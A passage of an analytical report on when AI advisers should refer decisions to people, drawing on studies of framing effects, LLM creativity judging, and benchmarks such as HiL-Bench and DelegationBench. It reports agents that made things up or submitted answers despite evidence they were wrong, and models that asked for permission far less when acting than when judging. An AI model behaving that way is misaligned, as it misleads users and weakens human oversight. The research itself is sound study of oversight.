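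Altering or removing a minor detail changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is no more than chance variation, since the models' verdicts changed about 8 per cent of the time on identical text. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3 per cent. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent, and moving the same instructions to the system message, which normally sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5 per cent.

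When the researchers gave no instructions, the verdict differed in 55 per cent of cases. Some of these differences may come from the method, because another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and two people who did the same job agreed on only 66 per cent of the replies.

In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's wish for a cup of Earl Grey, given that caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him.

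Flips like this are a useful signal because they were most common in ambiguous cases. Rewriting the post changed 54 per cent of the verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 9 per cent of those that blamed the other person. Running the same text several times is less informative. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a correlation between a model's inconsistency on identical text and its flips under rewriting of 0.37 to 0.71 in their summary, but 0.23 to 0.49 in their results. In about 38 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same through every minor edit but flipped when the point of view changed.

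The arts fund could therefore have its adviser judge each proposal twice, once in the artist's words and once in a neutral description, and send it to the panel if the verdicts differ. This takes little extra work. Some referrals will be unnecessary, because new wording can carry new information. For example, "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" may be evidence rather than a rhetorical trick.

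More seriously, this test cannot detect a stable bias. In the kidney study, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preference in all 14 scenarios when the researchers shuffled the questions, swapped the patients or removed the chat history. A test based on such changes would have flagged none of the scenarios, although people disagreed about them. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. If so, the test will flag fewer questions, even if people disagree as much as before.

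### Irreversible harm and people without a say

The remaining two signals depend on what a decision does, so they can work even when the adviser's answers are stable and everyone seems to agree. Suppose a new mural would cover an old one by an artist who has died. The fund counts a wrong decision as 240, which would pay for repainting a wall, but no amount of money would bring the old mural back. Residents could not correct the mistake if they later learned more about the artist or changed their minds, which is a good reason to ask first.

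However, a system that used irreversibility to decide when to ask people would not ask about the mayor's portrait, because the fund can paint over it, but would ask about harmless decisions, such as throwing away dried-up paint. Sometimes the delay caused by asking does irreversible harm. In the kidney scenarios, a patient who does not receive the kidney is likely to die within a year, and a donated kidney would not stay usable through a long debate. When there is no time to ask about each case, people need to set the rules in advance.

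Robinson uses the term "decision subjects" for everyone whom a decision affects in a morally significant way. A decision can affect people directly, as when a system admits a traveller to a country, or indirectly, for instance by injuring a friend or, more subtly, by slightly changing the economy. Robinson assumes for simplicity that the system knows who all these people are, but the arts fund has only the names of the artist and the owner of the wall, not those of the people in the hostel across the street. A survey of registered voters might show nearly unanimous support for a mural simply because it left those people out.

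Looking for people without a say can catch such cases, but almost any public decision affects somebody slightly. The signal is usable only if it is limited to people who would be significantly worse off and whom nobody involved in the decision represents. An elected council may already speak for most residents of the street, but it is less likely to speak for people in the hostel who cannot vote.

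### Whether people should have the last word

Even if the signals work perfectly, someone might ask why people would answer the question better than the machine. Robinson points out that banning AI decisions wherever people disagree morally would lose most of the technology's benefits, including its speed and ability to handle complex data.

Some philosophers propose "artificial moral advisors". *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) examines a version by Giubilini and Savulescu, in which users state their moral principles and the software works out what those principles require. The software would have no emotions or favourites, and would give the same advice whenever the circumstances and principles were the same. Supporters argue that people, by contrast, are biased, inattentive and swayed by how a question is framed.

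Liu and colleagues accept that people are inconsistent but doubt that software can fix this, because they think nobody has a stable set of principles to declare. They note that people's values shift with experience, for example after watching the video of George Floyd's murder, and consider this flexibility useful. That is plausible when people change their minds after learning something, but less plausible when a panel refuses murals because it is late and its members want to leave.

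The results on wording weaken the other half of the argument, since they show that present models are also subject to framing effects. Neither people nor models therefore have a clear advantage in reliability. However, the biases of a varied panel may partly cancel out, whereas a single adviser applies the same bias to all 1,000 proposals. This supports asking people with different backgrounds more than it supports asking people simply because they are human.

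The kidney study illustrates the argument from *legitimacy*. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to how many years a patient would gain and how many hours they could work afterwards, and less to how long the patient had waited. No public body asked the developers of general-purpose models to choose between these priorities. However, a majority can be unjust, as Delphi's failures over the rights of homeless people suggest. That is a reason to protect certain rights from any panel's verdict, but not to leave the choice to the developers.

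A third argument concerns moral understanding. Liu and colleagues discuss Lara and Deckers' objection that users of a moral adviser would be too passive, because their only decision would be whether to follow it. If people stop practising moral judgement, they may become worse at it. An adviser could give its reasons, and someone who grasps a good reason understands the case better wherever the reason came from. But the models' explanations may be a poor guide to how well founded a verdict is. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the posts in the third person, the explanations became more confident, although the facts were the same.

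*Responsibility* is another reason to involve people. Liu and colleagues argue that whoever receives the advice remains responsible for what they do with it, even if they accept it without thinking. Residents can demand an explanation from a committee member and replace her, which they cannot do with a model. But this accountability matters little if she approves whatever the adviser suggests.

Studies of how people rate moral advice seem to suggest the opposite. Dickerson and colleagues cite several in which people found advice from language models more balanced or empathetic than human advice. Howe and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with professional advice columnists, and Dillion and colleagues (2025) state in their title that a language model "rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise".

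The word "perceived" in that title matters, because a high rating shows only that readers found the advice thoughtful or convincing. To show that the advice was right, researchers would need a separate standard, and people who disagree about a moral question usually disagree about the standard too. A rating of a single answer also doesn't show whether the model would have given the opposite answer if the question had been worded differently. Researchers could collect pairs of opposite verdicts on the same dilemma and have separate groups of readers rate them. If both verdicts scored well, the ratings would mostly reflect the quality of the writing. The same doubt applies to the ethicist, whose columns also persuade by being well written. The ratings are still evidence that readers do not find machine advice obviously inferior.

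People may also like an adviser's advice without wanting the adviser to decide. Dickerson and colleagues note that people remain reluctant to give machines moral authority and may discount a decision they believe an AI made. The experiments with the unhelpful employee suggest that this depends on the decision. When participants saw one manager's verdict on the employee, it made no significant difference whether the manager was a human or an AI. When they saw two opposing verdicts, they preferred the AI's only if the AI approved of the refusal to help and the human condemned it. The researchers suggest that approval from a human may look like an endorsement of revenge, but they did not measure this. If people accept a machine's verdict only when it goes one way, their agreement with it is poor evidence that they want the machine to decide.

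## Recognising creative questions that need human judges

Most of the arts fund's proposals, such as a design showing a heron in a marsh, raise no moral question. The fund still has to decide whether each design is good enough to pay for, and it cannot look up the right answer. To find out whether a model can make that decision as well as people, researchers first need to know how well people make it.

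### Measuring quality without an answer key

The usual method is the *consensual assessment technique*, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982. Several qualified judges rate each work independently, and researchers use the average as the work's score only if the ratings agree closely enough to show a shared judgement. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports that several studies of machine-generated research ideas use the technique because pooled scores reduce bias. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) calls it reliable but labour-intensive.

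Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, had three trained raters score 1,103 ideas from 1 to 7. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.45, and the average of all three had a reliability of 0.71. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two figures:

reliability of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

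With r = 0.45 and three raters, this gives 1.35 ÷ 1.90, or 0.71. With six raters, it gives 0.83. Averaging helps because the raters' quirks partly cancel out.

Judges can agree and still be wrong. Three painters who all find herons boring, for example, will agree about the marsh because they share the same taste. The technique measures what a certain kind of judge thinks, so the result depends on who the judges are, and choosing artists for a panel is a separate problem.

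### What models count as creative

Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. Some concern the work itself, such as its rarity, artistry and ease of use, while others concern its surroundings, such as its brand or whether it is fashionable. Lyu and colleagues asked six language models how important each standard is to a product's creativity, repeating every question 100 times. On average, the models rated 17 of the 26 standards above the midpoint of the scale. But the researchers' rule counts a standard only if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies above the midpoint, and only 11 standards meet that rule according to the published intervals.

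The models also differed from one another in how many standards they used. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each used 20, DeepSeek V3 and ERNIE 3.5 each used 14, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 11. All six put novelty first and gave little weight to most of the standards about context. On average, they rated the importance of a well-known brand at 1.7 out of 7.

A model's stated criteria may not determine its scores, so the second study compared actual ratings. The 1,103 ideas came from 293 people, who had responded to two workplace problems and a question about saving water. The correlation between the six models' average rating and the three raters' average was 0.50. For individual models, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. The models with the broadest standards had the highest correlations, but with only six models, something else could explain the pattern.

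With a correlation of 0.50, the models and the raters would put two randomly chosen ideas in the same order about two times out of three, compared with half the time by guessing. One person would do only slightly better. Judging by how well the three raters agreed, a fourth rater like them would correlate at about 0.57 with their average, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. But a second panel of three such raters would reach about 0.71, while pooling all six models did no better than using GPT-4.1 mini alone. The pool included weaker models, but the result also suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes. On questions like these, the fund would therefore gain little by asking one person and considerably more by asking three.

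The third study tested the effect of context directly. In it, 1,195 people each read a description of one of 15 products from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Some also read one sentence about the product's brand, market or reputation. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by an average of 0.18 points, but the models' ratings by only 0.01, which was not a reliable change. Sentences about fashion (0.33) and brand prestige (0.29) raised people's ratings most. When the sentence was about credibility or social approval, the difference between people and models was not significant.

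The people may not have judged better. A famous brand does not make a gadget more original, and Lyu and colleagues suggest using models for the early screening of research proposals, where the proposer's status should not count. The fund might likewise want its adviser to ignore an artist's fame. But ignoring the extra sentence would be a serious fault if that sentence explained that the street was a marsh until the city drained it, and that herons used to nest there. The study did not test that kind of information, so it is only indirect evidence about local meaning.

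### Verdicts that depend on the judging model

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five recent language models. In a blind test, 115 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories on 11 qualities. For the stories by people, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. A correlation of 0.23 means that, ignoring ties, the model and the people ranked about 62 per cent of story pairs in the same order. Each story received only about two human ratings, so chance variation explains some of the disagreement.

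People saw no significant difference in creativity between the machine-written and human-written stories. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 and the human-written stories an average of 4.90. An adviser that scored this way could not rank AI-written proposals, and an artist who worked without AI could never outscore them. Newer models may use more of the scale.

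The choice of judging model can reverse a verdict. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) paired a person's critique with a model's critique of photographs posted on Reddit for criticism. Four other models chose which critique in each pair would help the photographer more. The table shows how often each of the four preferred critiques by InternVL3-8B, a small model, to those by people.

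| Judging model | Preferred the small model's critique |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% |

The four judges largely agreed about how similar the critiques in each pair were, so they seem to have differed over what makes a critique useful. But all four preferred critiques by Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 to the human ones in 84 to 99 per cent of pairs, and in most pairs even when those models had to write about as briefly as people do. Nobody asked people which critiques were more useful, so the study cannot show which judge was right. Still, it shows that if a fund replaced its adviser with a newer model, designs it would have refused last year could pass.

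### How closely models and people agree

Some studies report much better results for models. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, compared pairs of research proposals. Models agreed with two experienced researchers on which proposal would have more impact in 77 per cent of cases, and on which was more original in 72 per cent. Each figure rests on 60 judgements, so it could easily be 10 points off. Many of the pairs may also have been easy to judge. One proposal in each pair was a reconstruction of a funded project, and the model judges usually preferred these to proposals by ordinary models.

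*Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) cites an earlier experiment using a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses for everyday objects. A model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.49 with people's ratings, higher than the 0.39 between people. But another experiment, on a complex task with several steps, found a correlation of only 0.31. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) also tested unusual uses and found that a model agreed with people on originality about 84 per cent as much as two people agreed with each other. The figure was lower for usefulness and surprise. All the model judges in *CreativityPrism* (2025) passed a test against human annotators, but the paper had kept only tasks on which people agreed at least moderately.

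These studies use different measures, so the next table converts several of them into the approximate share of pairs that a model and people would rank the same way.

| Task | Reported agreement | Same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual uses for objects | Rank correlation 0.49 | 75% |
| Research proposals | 72–77% of pairs | 72–77% |
| Workplace and water-saving ideas | Correlation 0.50 | 67% |
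| Stories by people | Rank correlation 0.23 | 62% |
| Complex task with several steps | Correlation 0.31 | 60% |

The results are closer together on this scale than they first appear. Other results are worse. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.159 between models' and human reviewers' scores, which is equivalent to ranking about 55 per cent of pairs in the same order. The models did best on short answers to a familiar test, but the studies are too few and too different to show that the task explains this.

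Experts do not always agree with one another either. Kargupta and colleagues' two researchers agreed about impact on 12 of 15 proposals and about originality on 13 of 15. In the photography study, two people rated how similar pairs of critiques were, and gave the same score to only 32 per cent of the pairs. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), which concerns business advice, 16 experts rated the same material, and the average correlation between two experts was 0.158. A model matched the experts' average more closely than that, but an average is easier to match than one person. Even with so little agreement, a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, so 0.34 is the fairer benchmark for the model.

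A model can predict a panel's average score perfectly and still not show how divided the panel is, which the fund needs to know. A mural that half the panel scores 7 and the other half scores 1 has the same average as a mural that everyone scores 4. A city might well want the first mural, or at least want to hear why people love it.

### Why scores for single works miss sameness

Suppose the fund can pay for ten murals, and many artists ask the same image program for ideas about the river. The program keeps suggesting herons. Each artist ends up with a better design than they would have made alone, so the adviser gives ten heron designs 8 points each and ten varied designs 7 points each. The heron designs total 80 points and the varied designs 70, so the city gets ten herons, even though every score may be fair. Each score reflects only one mural, so a human judge who sees the designs one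 at a time will miss the repetition too.

Kargupta and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing two versions of a model that writes research proposals. One was trained only on the quality of the final proposal, and the other was also rewarded for its intermediate steps. The second version beat a reference proposal on originality in 62 per cent of comparisons, compared with 56 per cent for the first. But its proposals covered a narrower range of approaches, equivalent to about 6.0 equally common types out of a possible seven, instead of 6.6, and their predicted citations were slightly lower. Anyone who compared proposals only on originality, one pair at a time, would have concluded that the extra reward was an improvement.

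The photography study found a similar lack of variety in models' critiques. People mentioned composition in 48 per cent of their critiques, while all nine models mentioned it in more than 97 per cent. Models also repeated themselves across several critiques of the same photograph, whereas people raised different points.

These results concern models working alone. Tutone and colleagues cite earlier research on how language models tend to make writing more alike, but the effect on artists depends on how much of a suggestion they keep. For example, an artist who replaces the heron with a construction crane has used the program without copying it.

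Asking a model to judge variety directly may not solve the problem. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five model judges agreed less about the diversity of a set of responses (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about quality (0.59) or novelty (0.65). Software can count herons reliably enough, but the fund cannot work out from that count how much quality to give up for a tenth mural that shows something else.

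### Signals for asking

Disagreement between models is an easily checked sign that a creative question may need a human judge. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), one of the researchers rated 60 works without seeing the scores of three model judges. The researcher agreed with the majority of the models on 66 per cent of judgements, and on 75 per cent when all three models agreed. This implies agreement only about half the time when the models were split. The fund could run two or three models and ask the panel when the models differ. But this would miss many cases, since the researcher also disagreed with a quarter of the unanimous verdicts.

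The fund should also consult human judges when a work's value depends on *local or cultural context*. In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had seven models and five people rate 200 short Persian literary texts. For the human-written texts, the models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.40 on average for originality, but only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Showing the models sample ratings, pooling their votes and having them debate brought no consistent improvement. The study did not include matching texts in English, so it cannot show that the Persian setting caused the gap.

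The rewording test for moral questions will not detect such cases, because a model that ignores context will give the heron the same rating with and without the sentence about the drained marsh. Something else has to trigger a referral to human judges, such as a question on the application form about local people, places, events or traditions. Most murals refer to something local, so the question could cover only references that a viewer must recognise to understand the work.

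*Departure from familiar forms* is a reason to ask a person because the fund estimates the adviser's chance of being right from the adviser's record on similar proposals. There may be no similar proposals for a poem in living moss that becomes readable as it grows, so the fund would have no estimate to compare with its threshold. Models may also undervalue such work. When asked, they rate novelty as very important, but Llama 3.3 70B gave lower marks for originality to stories whose wording was harder for it to predict. It also gave high marks to machine-written stories, which may partly explain this result if those stories were more predictable. Many unusual proposals will be bad, so the fund will often pay 60 for a refusal, but asking makes it less likely to miss a good one.

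When a work belongs to a set whose variety matters, the fund should ask the panel about the whole set. The panel needs to see the full shortlist together, along with photographs of the murals already on nearby walls. One long meeting might cost less than the 600 needed for ten separate reviews, which could still leave the city with ten murals of herons. Systems such as Botto, an AI artist whose community votes on its images, should also ask about the set.

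## Testing whether a system asks when it should

Once the fund has settled which cases need a panel, it still has to check that its adviser sends them there. Two measures used together test this better than a count of the adviser's questions, because an adviser can ask many questions about things that don't matter. A gap is something the adviser needs from a person to do a task. *Recall* is the share of a task's gaps that the adviser asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that address a gap.

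Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH*, combine the two into a score called *Ask-F1*, which is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and a system asks 50 questions that cover four of them. Its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8 per cent. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5 per cent. An ordinary average would give 44 per cent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a system cannot get a good score by asking about everything.

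*CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when the model decides whether to ask. Another method has the model write several programs and asks about differences in how they behave, but many of its questions are unnecessary.

Ask-F1 weights needless questions and missed gaps equally, which may not match an organisation's costs. Suppose one adviser asks ten questions and covers all five gaps, while another asks three questions and covers three gaps. The second has the higher Ask-F1, 75 per cent against 67. But if each question costs 60 and each missed gap costs 240, the first costs less, 600 against 660. The arts fund should therefore look at precision and recall separately and apply its own costs.

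### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues' test, HiL-Bench, has 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

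A system that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of the gaps, because most become visible only once it has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not inspect the database, its recall fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

The system can put questions to a simulated person, played by another language model. If that model judges that a question asks for missing information, it supplies the information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The table compares how many tasks each tested model solved when given all the information with how many it solved when it had to ask for what was missing. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

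| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
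| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant.

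Success rates fall sharply partly because a system must find every gap to solve a task. If Opus 4.6 had a 61 per cent chance of finding each gap in a database task, independently of the others, it would find all four in about 14 per cent of single attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once about 36 per cent of the time, which is close to the 39.3 per cent of tasks it actually solved. A model can therefore ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks, so recall is a better guide than the success rate to how often it notices that something is missing.

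A model may notice a problem and still not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, even though it could have asked. In eight, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

A later table covers some newer models, but not the leading models of autumn 2026. GPT-5.5 solved 32 per cent of the software tasks, more than twice as many as the next best model, but only 27 per cent of the database tasks.

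The simulated person is also stricter than most colleagues would be, rejecting broad questions and filling at most one gap per question. *SWE-Clar* (2026), another test for coding agents, uses a simulated client that answers broader questions, and a second model checks the client's replies. *SWE-Clar* also scores what an agent has learned about the requirements separately from the software it writes, so poor programming does not lower the agent's score for questioning.

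### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

With four gaps, finding one is worth 0.55 points in total, so asking a question is worthwhile if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding a gap. With the arts fund's costs, the threshold would be 25 per cent, because a question costs a quarter as much as an error. An organisation that trained its own adviser could set the rewards to match its costs.

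After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model improved in precision and recall on 30 new tasks of that type and solved more of them. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, with smaller gains. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognising uncertainty it cannot resolve. However, the same procedure produced the gaps in both types of task, so the model may partly have learned to recognise planted gaps. Testing it on gaps that arose by accident would help settle this.

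### Changing one feature at a time

An adviser can score well on a set of cases without responding to the features that make asking necessary. Pochampally's DelegationBench tests for this with *matched pairs*, scenarios that differ in a single feature. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 p.m. The user asks for the move in the first scenario, but only for a review of the calendar in the second. Other pairs vary the stakes, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result.

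The benchmark has 156 scenarios, including 48 matched pairs. Three computer-science students labelled every scenario, and ten models judged each one five times. For comparison, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule is to ask for information if a scenario contains a phrase that suggests something is missing, to ask for permission if it contains a risky word outside the user's instruction, and otherwise to act.

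This rule agreed with the annotators' majority on 69.1 per cent of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models became less likely to act, as intended, in 22 to 34 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators most often, at 73.4 per cent, yet raising the stakes did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

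A system can also respond too strongly. The annotators became less willing to act in only 20 of the 48 pairs. When the user had not requested the action, their votes for acting fell from 81 to 53 per cent, while the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The models treated the limits of the request as a firm rule, though annotators were often willing to go beyond them.

It is hard to write pairs that differ in only one respect. Of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding the faulty pairs reduced the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol from 42 to 12 points and increased the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 from 65 to 100.

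The format of the question also affected how often models acted. Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, and the largest change in a model's rate of acting ranged from 4.2 points for Opus 4.8 to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. A model tested in only one format can therefore look much more or less cautious than it would in another.

### Judging and acting

In the main test, the models only judged an action that somebody else had proposed. Pochampally then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and they could always stop and ask the user. The table shows how often they asked for permission in each setting.

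| Model | When judging | When acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

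Every model asked less often when it had to act. If the fund had used the first test to find the most cautious adviser, it would have chosen Flash-Lite, which asked less often than eight of the other models when it had to act.

Little of the drop seems to have the harmless explanation that the models chose safer actions for themselves and so had less to ask about. Two reviewers examined a sample of the models' actions in 29 scenarios where the text contained everything needed to work out the proposed action. One estimated that 94 per cent of the calls to the proposed tool did what the original proposal had described, and the other estimated 96 per cent. In the same scenarios, Flash-Lite had chosen to act in 45.5 per cent of its judgements, but when it had the tools it called the proposed one in 81.4 per cent of runs.

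The experiment cannot show what caused the drop, because several things changed at once. When acting, the models saw no proposed action, answered in a different format, and received a prompt that did not mention permission. Any of these differences could have made them less likely to ask.

Models that do ask seem to respect a refusal. In a separate study, Pochampally gave models from five families a written policy and replied "no" when they asked for permission. None took the forbidden action in any of 268 runs.

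### A matched-pair test for murals

HiL-Bench and DelegationBench cover missing facts and permissions in coding and office work. Neither tests taste or contested values. HiL-Bench even excludes them by design, because each gap must have a single unambiguous answer. But a designer could use matched pairs to test whether an adviser recognises such questions. The arts fund might write pairs like these:

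| What changes | The adviser may decide | The panel should decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How residents divide | 95 per cent would accept the mayor's portrait | 55 per cent would accept it |
| Whether the fund can undo the decision | The wall is blank | The wall carries the last mural by an artist who has died |
| Who has to live with it | The wall faces an empty warehouse | The wall faces the hostel |
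| Local meaning | Herons have never lived nearby | Herons nested there until the city drained the marsh |

The test also needs pairs in which the adviser's decision should stay the same. One pair could differ only in the artist's fame. Another could call the colour of a border "controversial" in one version and "unusual" in the other, to catch an adviser that reacts to keywords. DelegationBench includes a similar check, which uses "permanently delete" or "remove" for either a disposable file or somebody's thesis.

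The adviser should make these decisions with working tools, one for accepting or refusing the mural and one for sending it to the panel. The designer should run each version several times and in more than one wording, then count the pairs in which the adviser asks more often in the version meant for the panel, and the control pairs in which its behaviour does not change. An adviser that sends everything to the panel would have an Ask-F1 of 67 per cent on the pairs in the table, with 100 per cent recall and 50 per cent precision, even though its decision would not change within any pair.

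The majority's verdict should also be equally easy to predict in both versions, or the test may only measure the adviser's confidence. For the mayor's portrait, the designer could state the result of a large survey in both versions, so that the majority's verdict is equally clear and only the size of the minority differs.

The hardest part is deciding which cases belong in the right-hand column. A designer can check whether a file name is missing, but people may disagree about whether a heron needs a panel. Even for office errands, Pochampally's three annotators split two to one on 70 of the 156 scenarios. For murals, the designer should ask a larger and more varied group, including people who live near the walls, and keep the full vote as well as the majority's answer. An adviser that decides a case alone makes a much more obvious mistake if 95 per cent want the panel to see it than if 60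 per cent do.

### What happens in ordinary use

Tests with planted gaps cannot show how often such gaps arise in real work. Records of real use can show how often agents ask, but they rarely show which necessary questions agents failed to ask. These records are therefore better evidence of precision (the share of an agent's questions that were necessary) than of recall (the share of necessary questions that it asked).

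Anthropic published a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. According to Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, a software vendor's summary of the study, the agent offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops and tried to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent. Some of those choices may involve taste, but these categories do not show how many.

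An agent can also ask questions that mainly help it finish. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examined one project in which a person and Claude Code worked to make software run faster. The agent asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. The large improvements came after the person used their own questions to send the agent to look elsewhere or to reject its claim that it had reached a limit. This is only one project, but it shows why the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of their value.

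Many users seem to rely on correcting the agent afterwards. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that the most common type of user had a stable goal and corrected the agent's output in detail. Correcting output can be less work than answering questions in advance if the output is easy to change. It suits a mural less well, because the fund would find out what residents think only after the artist had painted the wall.

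Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent shows them. The high approval rate does not prove that users fail to read the prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, and careful users would also approve 97 per cent of the prompts if that share of the commands were safe.

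An experiment in the same post gives stronger evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But the programmer Simon Willison, writing about the results on his blog, agrees that the fatigue is real, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the same "approval fatigue" among people who supervise agents.

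*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its actions automatically, without reviewing each one, in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among experienced users, the share rises to more than 40 per cent.

The simulated person in HiL-Bench never gets tired and always gives the registered answer to a good question. But with reviewers who miss 86 per cent of dangerous commands, an adviser could ask at the right moments and still prevent few mistakes.

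## Choosing whom to ask

Suppose the adviser is right to refer the former mayor's portrait to people. The fund could show it to three painters, to its arts committee, to 200 randomly chosen residents, or to everyone who can see the wall from home. These panels could easily reach different verdicts, so whoever chooses the panel partly decides the case. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, point out that developers who leave a moral question to a group still make moral choices, including who should take part and how to combine the answers.

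### Expertise and standing

*Expertise* is knowledge or skill that makes a person's answer more likely to be right. *Standing* is a claim to be heard, usually because the decision affects the person. For a mural of the mayor on a damp brick wall, a muralist from another city has the expertise to see that the paint will flake, but she won't have to live with the mural. Someone in the hostel opposite has standing because they will see it every morning, even if they know nothing about paint.

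The threshold formula includes a panel's error rate but not anyone's claim to be heard. Learning-to-defer systems also leave out such claims, because they send each case to whoever has matched past verdicts at the lowest cost. If painters gave those verdicts, the system will learn to send cases to people who judge like painters.

Expertise and standing can overlap. Older residents may be the only people who remember the herons in the marsh, which makes them experts on what the mural means. In other cases the fund can split the question, asking painters whether the design will work on that wall and residents whether they want the mayor on it.

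| Panel | What it knows best | Authority it lends | Main cost | Whom it tends to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artists and other practitioners | Craft and artistic tradition | Professional reputation | Fees and long discussions | Residents, and artists whom the organisers do not know |
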